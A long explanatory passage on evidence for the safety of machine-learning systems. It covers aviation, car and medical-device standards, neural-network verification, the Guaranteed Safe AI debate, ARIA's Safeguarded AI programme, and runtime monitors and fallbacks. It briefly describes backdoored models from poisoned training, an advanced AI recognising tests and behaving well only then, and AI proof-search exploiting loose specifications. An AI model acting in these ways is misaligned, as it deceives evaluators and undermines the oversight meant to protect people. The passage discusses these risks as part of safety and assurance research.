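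EASA permits but does not require formal methods. It reports that its joint project with Collins Aerospace concluded that these methods can help show stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for some of the concept paper's main objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods as one of several options EASA is exploring. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools or methods meet the objectives. A supplier can therefore submit a proof of local robustness without knowing how much weight EASA will give it.

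EASA also limits how much can depend on a learned model. Aviation grades software by the worst effect of its failure, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only at level C or lower. The NPA excludes models that keep learning in operation, so any retraining must be done offline and the update documented.

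### The joint aviation standard

Aircraft makers need approval on both sides of the Atlantic, and they usually get it by following a standard that both authorities recognise. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on one for machine learning since 2019. The committee missed its June 2026 target for publishing the standard, which is called both ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

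SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), outlines the seventh draft of the standard. The draft sets objectives for each stage of development, from data management to model verification, and makes them stricter as the effects of a failure get worse. A developer could presumably use formal proofs to meet some of the verification objectives. The first edition covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples, and only assurance level C and below.

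The first issue also leaves out information security. A developer could meet the data-quality objectives in that issue by checking that the records are complete and correctly labelled, without showing that nobody tampered with them. EUROCAE plans a separate report on security, also due at the end of December.

The FAA has approved a way to show compliance for at least one machine-learning project. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, which means a failure would have only minor effects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company described the network and its operational domain, explained how it collected the data and trained the model, and supplied test results. The FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could satisfy the existing rules. This is a much easier case than a system that controls the aircraft,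 because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

### Standards for neural networks and cars

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the international standard closest to the mathematics of verification. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The developer has to state a property, define the inputs over which it should hold, and choose a method that can prove or refute it. The standard covers four kinds of property:

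- **Stability:** the output stays the same, or within a stated range, across a set of inputs.
- **Sensitivity:** the output changes by no more than a stated amount when the inputs change.
- **Relevance:** the inputs that influence the output are the ones that should.
- **Reachability:** a system that uses the network repeatedly can or cannot arrive at a particular state.

For the toy monitor, a developer could present the proof at ε = 0.2 as evidence of stability. The standard would not determine whether 0.2 is enough, which depends on how far the sensors drift. EASA's machine-learning research project, *MLEAP Project* (2023), set out to align its definitions with the ISO/IEC 24029 series and treated formal methods as one approach alongside experiments and statistics. A draft ISO/IEC specification on verifying AI systems recommends formal techniques, especially for safety-critical uses.

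ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on two older standards, one for faults in a car's electronics and one for hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as when low sun blinds a camera. It requires the manufacturer to provide an assurance argument, a structured case that the risk from the AI component is acceptably low. The evidence must include safety requirements for the component, requirements for its datasets, test results, an analysis of likely errors, and plans for monitoring the cars on the road.

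An argument of this kind can expose a missing step. If a manufacturer claims that its cameras work at night, a reviewer can ask how many night-time recordings the test set contained. But the reviewer still has to judge whether that number is enough, because ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general minimum.

### Planned changes to medical AI

Retraining a model weakens the evidence from earlier tests, and this is a particular problem for medical devices, which need authorisation before sale. In the United States, a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, however, US law has allowed manufacturers to obtain approval for certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

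- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the new version and releasing it;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Suppose the maker of a sepsis alert wants to retrain it on each hospital's records. The plan could require a test on 5,000 later visits to the same hospital, and allow release only if the new version finds at least 60% of sepsis cases and is right about at least 15% of the patients it flags. Anyone with the test results can check whether a new version met these conditions. If it did not, the hospital keeps the old version.

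The plan fixes the threshold before the manufacturer sees the result, which removes the temptation to adjust it afterward, but the test can still be a poor one. Dutta and colleagues found that the measured performance of a sepsis model depends on how sepsis is defined. A manufacturer that chose a lenient definition in its plan could follow the plan and still release a worse model. The FDA's reviewers therefore have to examine the definition and the test data as well as the numerical limits.

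### The specification gap

A requirement for a driverless car might be "detect every pedestrian". To prove it, a verifier would need to establish that

for every scene in the operational domain that contains a pedestrian, the network reports a pedestrian in the camera's picture of that scene.

Engineers can make part of this precise by defining "report" as drawing a box that overlaps the person by at least half, and by limiting the domain to people within 40 metres in daylight. But the verifier works with pixel values, and no formula over pixel values picks out all pictures of pedestrians. Those pictures include ones of a child half hidden by a parked car, a person in a wheelchair, and someone carrying a large mirror.

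Engineers therefore usually verify a different statement:

for every test picture x in which people have marked a pedestrian, and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the network reports a pedestrian in x′.

This covers infinitely many pictures, but nearly all of them show the same person in the same place with slightly altered pixels. A network could satisfy the second statement for 10,000 test pictures and still miss every wheelchair user if none of those pictures showed one.

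The two statements can also conflict. A perturbation set may contain a picture whose right answer differs from the original's, and the local property then requires a wrong answer. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues) examined how often this happens. They ran the verifier αβ-CROWN on networks that classify handwritten digits or small colour pictures, and collected the counterexamples it found. In one, small changes made a handwritten 0 look like a 6, and the network answered "6". The verifier correctly reported that the answer had changed, but most people would not call the new answer wrong.

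Afzal and colleagues used a group of other networks in place of an expert because people could not inspect thousands of pictures. They accepted a label if about 30% of the group chose it. They checked the group's judgements by eye for one network of each kind.

| Dataset | Counterexamples | Not real errors, according to the other networks | Not real errors, after the check by eye |
|---|---|---|---|
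| Handwritten digits | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| Small colour pictures | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The table uses the study's counts, although the study reports a slightly higher rate of 12.86% for the digits. By either figure, about nine in ten counterexamples were real errors, so local robustness is useful for finding faults in a network. But the other networks missed more than half of the cases that people considered harmless, so they are a poor substitute for an expert.

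Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser property, which allowed any label that was plausible for the original picture according to the group of nine networks. On the same digit network, the share of counterexamples that were not real errors fell to 3.2%. Across all the digit tests, the number of proofs rose from 1,572 to 1,682. The looser property is closer to what people want, but each new proof depends on the outputs of other networks. If three of the nine misclassify a 7 as a 1, the verifier will accept the same mistake in the network under test.

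The gap is much smaller when a network's inputs are physical quantities. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified receive distances, angles and speeds, so "an intruder is close and straight ahead" translates directly into ranges of inputs. The bearing estimator falls between these networks and a pedestrian detector. Engineers can specify that more vibration must not increase the estimate, but they have no formula for the correct number of hours.

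### From requirement to evidence

The same substitution occurs for most legal and regulatory requirements. The table pairs seven of them with the closest property that engineers can check.

| Requirement | Nearest checkable property | Evidence available | What remains unshown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate robustness (AI Act, Article 15) | The answer stays the same within ε of each test input | Proofs for small networks, attack tests for larger ones | Which ε is appropriate, and what happens under other kinds of change |
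| Data free of errors as far as possible (AI Act, Article 10) | Independent labellers agree, and the files match their hashes | Audits of samples, digital signatures | Mistakes that all labellers share, and faults in the original measurement |
| Measures against data poisoning (AI Act, Article 15) | A prediction stays the same despite up to r bad records | Certificates from partition and vote | Whether there are more than r bad records |
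| Stable behaviour across the operational domain (EASA) | The output stays within bounds in each cell of the domain | Proofs for networks with few inputs, tests for others | Empty cells, and conditions that nobody listed |
| Quantified generalisation bounds (EASA) | The average error on new data stays below a limit | A large independent test set | Errors in rare conditions or after a distribution shift |
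| Detect every pedestrian (an example for cars) | Detection survives small pixel changes in labelled pictures | Proofs for small networks, detection rates in road tests | Pedestrians unlike those in the pictures |
| Safe planned changes (FDA) | The retrained model passes a test fixed in advance | Test results for each version | Whether the test reflects the patients and the illness |

For most rows, more computing power would strengthen the evidence for the checkable property but wouldn't resolve what is in the last column. A faster verifier could prove robustness around every picture in a test set, but someone would still have to decide which pictures belong in the set. The cells of the operational domain are a partial exception, because better verifiers could cover more of them where the boundaries are already known.

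### Process evidence and product evidence

Because the finished model is hard to assess, regulators also examine how the developer built it. The process evidence they use includes records of data collection, training settings, reviews and corrections. It supplements product evidence, which comes from testing and measuring the model itself and proving properties of it.

One argument for process evidence is that nobody can test an aircraft system for billions of hours before approval. For the same reason, authorities have long relied on disciplined development for conventional software. Process records can also reveal errors that don't show in the model's results. If a developer accidentally used recordings of the same bearings for training and testing, the measured accuracy would look excellent, and only the record of how the developer divided the data would expose the mistake. Bezzecchi and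 colleagues add that good records let engineers trace a later failure to its cause. The SAE and EUROCAE committee argues that a systematic process limits both development errors and unintended behaviour.

The FAA has objected that the joint standard puts too much emphasis on development and too little on evaluating the model that will actually fly. In Bezzecchi and colleagues' account, the FAA expects applicants to define requirements for six characteristics of the model:

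- how precisely its outputs match the expected ones;
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational domain;
- its expected error on new data;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- its sensitivity to changes in the input;
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

The applicant then has to show that the deployed system meets these requirements.

The objection is stronger for machine learning than for conventional software, because no process record can link a network's weights to its requirements. Training also usually involves random choices, so the same process can produce models that behave differently. When Hu and colleagues repeated one poisoned training recipe, the backdoor worked far more often in some models than in others. An auditor who read only the recipe could not have known which model was the most dangerous.

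Product evidence can reveal faults that remain even after a sound process. Reviewers of the training records would hardly have predicted the counterexamples that verification tools found for the Collins bearing estimators. But the FAA's characteristics also have limits because expected error is only an average and engineers can usually measure sensitivity only around chosen inputs.

In practice, the two authorities differ mainly in emphasis. EASA also requires performance tests and generalisation bounds, and developers must show that moving a model from the training computer to the aircraft's hardware does not degrade it. The FAA reviewed how Collins had collected its data and trained the altitude network. Neither authority has treated the available evidence as enough for the most critical functions.

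Auditors also need to know what a good process looks like before they can judge process evidence. In March 2025, the United Kingdom and Germany warned the UN forum for vehicle regulations that the authorities approving cars lacked a frame of reference for auditing AI development, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of their proposal. Without one, an authority that receives thousands of pages of records from a manufacturer might have no agreed basis for rejecting them.

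How much evidence a developer needs also depends on how people use the output. In its paper for civil aviation directors, EASA proposes that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its results. Under that principle, an airline whose mechanics inspect every bearing before deciding whether to replace it could use the estimator with relatively little assurance. To skip inspections because the estimator predicts another 900 hours, the airline would have to qualify the estimator to a level that matches the risk.

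## The dispute over proving safety in the physical world

The proofs described so far mostly cover a network's inputs and outputs, but an airline that wants to skip inspections needs to know what will happen to its aircraft. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to prove properties of an AI system's effects on its surroundings. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Clark Barrett, a co-author of *Reluplex*. Critics such as Andrew Dickson responded that nobody will obtain strong proofs about the physical world in the near future.

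### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal combines three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system plans how many hours an aircraft may fly before mechanics next inspect a bearing. The three components could be:

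- **World model:** each hour of flight adds between 0.5 and 2 units of wear.
- **Specification:** wear never exceeds 100 units.
- **Verifier:** a plan of t hours, starting from wear of at most w, passes if w + 2t ≤ 100.

If wear is at most 60 now, a 20-hour plan passes because the worst-case wear is 60 + 2 × 20 = 100. A 21-hour plan fails, although the real bearing might finish with wear of only 70.5.

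This verifier checks the plan rather than the network that produced it, so it avoids the NP-complete problem of analysing the network and works even if the network is enormous or has a backdoor. A corrupted planner could waste the airline's money with needlessly short plans, but an unsafe plan could pass the verifier only if the world model was wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give as much confidence as proof, partly because an advanced system might recognise a test and behave well only then. They compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers achieved this with approximate models and safety margins, so the comparison supports careful modelling more than it supports proof.

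The proposal grades each component by how much safety it would provide. The table gives examples from each scale, with the level in brackets.

| Component | Low level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret (1) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
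| Specification | Human judges follow their intuitions (1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
| Verifier | Improvised tests (1) | Automated search for inputs that cause failures (4) | A proof of a limit on the failure probability, short enough for people to check (10) |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier strong enough only if it reaches at least level 8, where it can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. Developers can mix levels, for example by modelling sensors strictly and people loosely. In the bearing example, the proof is one line of arithmetic and reaches level 10. The world model reaches level 3 at best, so the airline's confidence depends almost entirely on the figure of 2 units per hour.

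### Dickson's objections

Dickson first challenged the world model. A computer program follows rules that are complete by definition, but physics, chemistry and biology offer no complete set of rules from which a verifier could derive what will happen. Engineers inferred the bearing's wear limit of 2 units per hour from earlier bearings, not from a law of nature, and a new lubricant could raise the true figure to 3. The bearing would then reach a wear of 120 after the approved 20 hours, even though the proof about the model would still be valid.

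Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, quotes and answers several of Dickson's arguments in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One concerns the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the program would run as designed, but no proof covered the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer.

A proof about the future also needs facts about the present, and Dickson doubted that anyone could measure them completely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells, which people have to observe.

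Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, and that the machine has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and hardware that reveals tampering, which could link a proof to a device, though somebody must still trust the hardware. In May 2026, Ammann still listed this kind of trust as an open problem in *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme.

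### Models that are cautious instead of exact

Ammann accepts that every guarantee concerns a model, but replies that the model only has to be true, not exact. In the bearing example, nobody has to predict the exact wear after 20 hours, as long as it really grows by no more than 2 units per hour. Mechanics also don't need an exact measurement at the start, as long as they know that wear is at most 60 units.

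The same approach might make some biological questions manageable. Dickson argued that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating the whole human body. Ammann answers that a screening program could instead reject any virus with a protein that would help it enter a human cell. This rule would also exclude some useful gene therapies. Checking for such proteins is a much narrower problem than simulating a body, but the program must never miss a dangerous pair of proteins, and a sequence that codes for a toxin could cause harm without infecting anyone.

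A model can also be too cautious to be useful. If engineers allowed for wear of up to 50 units per hour, their model would almost certainly be true, but the verifier would approve no flight longer than 48 minutes. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Another, in its Alignment Forum discussion, asked how anyone could build one for human psychology.

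Ammann considers the method a poor fit for chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do, but a good fit for power grids, supply chains and other well-understood systems. Even there, a model may be useful without a guarantee of its accuracy. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose developers approximated the bat's soft rubber in their model with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to compete with human players, but nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error.

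### Probabilities and short plans

Dickson thought that supporters wanted proofs of a zero failure rate, and that rough estimates would be a more reasonable aim. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can also establish that the chance of failure is at most 1%, say. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for including doubts about the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

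(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is 0.001 per flight, this gives about 90% for 100 flights but only 37% for 1,000. The true probability may be higher, since an error in the model does not always cause harm.

Engineers have to estimate ε from evidence, because the formula doesn't supply it. By the rule of three, they would need 3,000 independent flights with no excess wear to support a value of 0.001. A target of one failure in a billion hours would require as much testing as before, unless they had some other reason to trust the model. An attacker could also look for situations where the model is wrong, and ε would then be a poor measure of the risk.

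Short plans depend less on the model. For a two-hour flight that starts with a wear of 60, the specification holds even if wear grows by 20 units per hour, ten times the assumed maximum. The airline can then measure the bearing again and ask for a new proof. Ammann also describes systems in which the verifier only has to show that a simpler backup controller could still take over safely after the next step or two. This is easier to prove, but it requires a working backup and a state from which the backup can recover.

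Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets regulators challenge them, which is a real advantage. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker only needs a model good enough for one plan to work.

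The two sides disagree less than their strongest statements suggest. Ammann does not promise complete safety, and Dickson expects formal verification to remain useful for software and simplified models of vehicles. The main question is how many valuable physical systems have limits that are both reliable and tight enough to use, and answering it will require working demonstrations.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

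The largest attempt to provide such demonstrations is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. According to Ammann's 2026 plan, the programme originally aimed to use advanced AI in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) described nine teams that would work on quantitative guarantees for AI systems.

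The programme has since changed direction twice. It cancelled a competition to fund specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI was improving so fast that it would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof.

It then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that high-risk models had become openly available, contrary to the programme's original assumption. Ammann's plan adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027.

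ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Its existing physical projects will run to their scheduled end. In one of them, a team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers, built mathematical models of the processes and is now developing applications with companies. ARIA's account of the project includes no measured results and no guarantee for a working supply chain.

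ARIA attributed the change of direction to speed and politics, not a failed experiment, so the change does not show that Dickson was right. But before the programme ends, it will now probably provide little evidence on whether safety can be proved in the physical world. Physical systems remain a later goal in Ammann's plan.

Proofs are easier in cybersecurity because they concern programs with exact rules. DARPA, the US defence research agency, set a precedent between 2012 and 2017 by funding verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that expert attackers could not break the software. This is strong evidence that proof can protect software inside a physical machine, though the proofs did not cover the machine's mechanical parts.

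### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs about software used to take an enormous amount of work. Ammann reports that verifying seL4, an operating system core with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, one person verifies about 340 lines a year.

In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines for the proof checker Lean in 11 days, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems. In November, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) described how 1,000 AI agents reproduced the result, which took them 30 hours according to Imperatrice's *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (2026). The second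 run was about nine times as fast, but the first had used only dozens of agents, so the total work may not have fallen.

People can trust such a proof without reading 13 million lines, because a much smaller program checks every step. But they do have to check that the theorem is stated as they intended. For Fermat's theorem, this means reading one short statement. The classification of finite simple groups takes more care, because its statement has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions correctly.

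The hardest part of verifying software can be choosing what to prove. Ammann describes how a team used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This is a useful guarantee for widely used software, but a program that copied every file without compressing it would also meet the specification. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that the compressor never produced. An AI system that searches for any program with a valid proof could exploit such omissions, so getting the specification right matters more as proofs become easier to produce.

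Proof also cannot establish the facts in a world model. A thousand agents could check every flight plan in an airline's schedule against the limit of 2 units of wear per hour, but someone would have to measure bearings to find that limit. Dickson predicted that AI would help much less with modelling and specification than with proofs. Ammann expects AI to help with those tasks too, by drafting models and suggesting cases that people have overlooked. That could save experts much of their time, but they would still need observations to judge whether a draft was true.

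Making proofs easier to produce also does not make verification easy in the worst case. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property remains NP-complete, however capable the program that searches for one. Mathematicians had also already proved Fermat's Last Theorem on paper. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise it, notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude's proof follows an exposition from 1995. An airline asking about a new network has no such text to follow, and the property it wants proved may be false, as it sometimes was for the bearing estimator.

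AI can still help with networks by improving the verifiers, as Vibecheck's success suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues propose another option, which is to have AI replace all or part of a network with conventional software that is easier to verify. This could work for a bearing whose wear follows a known formula, but developers of a pedestrian detector would still face the specification gap.

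## Engineering measures that limit the harm of model errors

Companies already use learned models in cars and control systems, although nobody can prove that a detector finds every pedestrian. Engineers therefore try to keep a model's mistakes from causing harm. They can check each action before it takes effect, restrict where the system operates, add separate equipment, or give a person the power to intervene. All these protections must still work when the model fails.

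### Checking each action before it takes effect

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the main arrangement, in which a learned component proposes an action and a much simpler runtime monitor checks whether that action would keep the system within safe limits. If not, a fallback controller takes over. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback controller but don't need to verify the learned component.

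Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. A car with speed v and braking b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which here is 400/10 = 40. The safe envelope contains every state in which the distance d to the wall satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2b).

At this speed, a car 30 metres from the wall is already outside the envelope because no action can prevent the collision.

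Now let the car start 45 metres away, with a neural network that proposes an action five times a second:

1. The network proposes to hold the speed. The car would be 41 metres away at the next step, which is still enough to stop, so the monitor allows it.
2. The network again proposes to hold the speed. This would leave only 37 metres, so the monitor rejects the proposal.
3. The fallback controller brakes fully from 41 metres, and the car stops one metre from the wall.

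A short proof shows that a car that starts inside the envelope never leaves it, whatever the network proposes. The monitor allows only actions that keep the car inside. Full braking also keeps it inside, because each metre of braking shortens both the distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop by one metre. Developers can therefore retrain the network without repeating the proof, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, whereas retraining weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

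The proof assumes that the brakes perform as specified, that the measured distance and speed are correct, and that the monitor finishes its calculation in time. On a wet road, the brakes might achieve only half the assumed deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. The car would then need 80 metres to stop, and if it started braking at 41 metres, it would hit the wall at about 14 metres per second. This is a small example of Dickson's objection to proofs about the physical world.

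If a second neural network estimates the distance from a camera image, the guarantee is only as good as that estimate. Runtime assurance therefore suits problems where simple, trustworthy sensors supply everything the monitor needs. It helps much less with pedestrian detection, because the monitor would itself have to detect people in the road.

The system also needs a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane might have to circle at a safe height instead. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example from conventional software. The aircraft has a complex controller for good performance and a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps it within the limits of the earlier design.

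Overriding a model's actions does not always make a system safer. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested two ways of protecting learned controllers that keep small drones apart when satellite positioning is poor. Overriding unsafe actions brought no measurable improvement, but correcting the controller's inputs to reflect the worst case reduced near collisions by 90%. Both methods used the same worst-case estimate, but the override looked only one step ahead and so disrupted manoeuvres that took several steps. Input correction, however, relies on the learned controller to respond well to the corrected inputs.

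### The cost of needless interventions

For the guarantee to hold on wet roads, the engineer has to assume the weaker braking. The monitor then makes the car brake 80 metres from the wall even on a dry road, which is twice the necessary distance. Any uncertainty about the brakes, the sensors or the road widens the margin in the same way.

Even a low false-alarm rate can cause many needless interventions. A monitor that runs five checks a second runs 18,000 an hour, so if it wrongly intervenes in one check out of 10,000, it will brake needlessly almost twice an hour. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, there will be about 1,800 needless interventions for each justified one.

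Better safety filters can reduce collisions without intervening much more often. *ConDR* (2026) tested new filters in simulations of aircraft, other vehicles and a quadrotor drone. Without a filter, between 8.5% and 26.5% of runs ended in a collision. The new filters had the lowest collision rates of the methods compared, sometimes zero, and usually intervened about as often as the others, except on the quadrotor, where they intervened in 1.4% of time steps, compared with 0.6% for an earlier method.

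Needless interventions can also lead people to switch the protection off. When an F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, a system called Auto GCAS takes over, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a takeover would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a crash could be avoided. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

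The right balance between false alarms and missed detections depends on how much disruption an unnecessary intervention causes. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays people by a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid missing a person in the doorway.

### Collision-avoidance networks with a safety net

The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues verified are compressed versions of large tables. The tables list the best advice to the pilot or drone, such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict", for each combination of positions, angles and speeds on a grid. They are too large for most aircraft computers. The networks need far less memory but make mistakes.

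*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks gave the right answer in 92% to 99% of the states that required no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those that required one. A single accuracy figure would hide this weakness, because most states require no turn.

A safety net corrects such mistakes. Engineers run the network on every grid point and store the right answer for each point it gets wrong. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Together they give the right answer at every grid point, however bad the network is, but a worse network requires a longer list. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports results for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

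| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both systems are much smaller than the original tables, which would need at least 4,096 MiB. In the system for climbs and descents, the networks' 2% error rate amounts to about 800,000 exceptions, which take up 99% of the memory.

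The guarantee covers only the grid points. A real aircraft is nearly always between them, so the system uses the answer for the nearest grid point. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* describes an earlier design that used verifiers to cover whole boxes between grid points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds. The newer system for turns also assumes that both aircraft fly at one constant speed. A similar grid for the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion points per network instead of 53,792.

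Boniol and colleagues show that the task may not need a network. They stored the tables as binary decision diagrams, which work like flow charts of yes-or-no questions and store repeated branches only once. Each diagram reproduces one table exactly in less than 3 megabytes, while Boniol and colleagues give the size of the networks with a safety net as 65 megabytes or more. However, the diagrams store only the best advice, not the scores behind it, so they cannot yet handle several intruders at once.

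Matching the tables also doesn't guarantee safety. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against ten properties that researchers had earlier used to verify some of the networks, and four failed in at least one table. Someone has to decide whether the tables or the properties are wrong.

A safety net is possible here because engineers know the intended answer for every grid point. No such list exists for pictures of pedestrians.

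### Restricting the operational design domain

Engineers can also avoid using a model in conditions it handles badly. The airline that flies half its routes over deserts could use its bearing estimator only on temperate routes, which would reduce the failure rate from about one in 200 to one in 10,000. However, the airline would still have to replace bearings on a fixed schedule in half of its aircraft.

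This works because an airline knows where its aircraft fly. Driverless cars can likewise stay within a mapped area by comparing their position with the map. But a rule such as "do not enter active construction zones" is much harder to follow, because a zone can appear overnight. The car then has to recognise cones and signs, possibly with the same cameras and models whose errors the rule is meant to limit.

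Conditions can also change during a trip. If fog forms while a car is on a motorway, the car needs a safe way to leave its operational design domain, and stopping in a traffic lane may not be safe.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Some runtime monitors compare each input with the training data and raise an alarm if it differs too much. They can catch obvious problems, such as a sensor reading far outside its normal range, but their performance has a mathematical limit.

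The limit is the total variation distance δ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the same measure as in the lethal dose conjecture. The probability of an alarm can differ between the two by at most δ, so any monitor that judges one input at a time must satisfy

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ δ.

Suppose readings from desert and temperate routes overlap so much that δ is 0.3. A monitor that raises false alarms for 1% of temperate readings can detect at most 31% of desert readings, whatever its design. Judging many readings together can improve detection because small differences add up, but it delays the alarm.

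Designers also rarely know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. A monitor has to accept nearly all familiar inputs, so it will accept any new kind of input that resembles them. An attacker can look for such inputs.

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would not detect every error, because a model can give a wrong answer on a familiar input. For example, a new lubricant might change the relation between vibration and wear but leave the vibration readings in their usual range. The wear estimates would then be wrong, but the monitor would raise no alarm. The monitor could also raise an alarm for an unusual reading that the model handles correctly.

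Operators need some correct labels to tell these cases apart. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tested a system that can request a few correct labels before it reacts to an alarm. In three tests, the share of needless interventions during periods when the model was already safe enough fell from 16–19% to 9–13%. An airline could similarly inspect a few bearings after each alarm, although inspections take longer than labelling pictures.

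### When protections fail together

Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses 1% of errors. If the two kinds of failure are independent, an error gets past the monitor once in

1,000 × 100 = 100,000 hours.

But if the monitor misses 20% of the errors the model actually makes, one gets through every 5,000 hours, 20 times as often.

A monitor can miss a larger share of the model's real errors than of the artificial errors used to test it. Engineers might test it with artificial errors in clear weather and find that it misses 1%. If half of the model's real errors happen in clear weather and half in fog, where the monitor misses 39%, the overall miss rate is (1% + 39%)/2 = 20%. To discover this, the engineers would have to measure the miss rate on the model's own errors. If the model makes one error every 1,000 hours, collecting 100 errors would take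 about 100,000 hours.

The best-known evidence that failures are rarely independent is the experiment with 27 program versions that Butler and Finelli cited. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published it in 1986. Programmers at two universities wrote the versions separately from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson tested each one on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers working separately made mistakes on the same ones.

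Those were conventional programs, so the factor of ten does not carry over to neural networks. However, networks trained on the same data are also likely to share errors.

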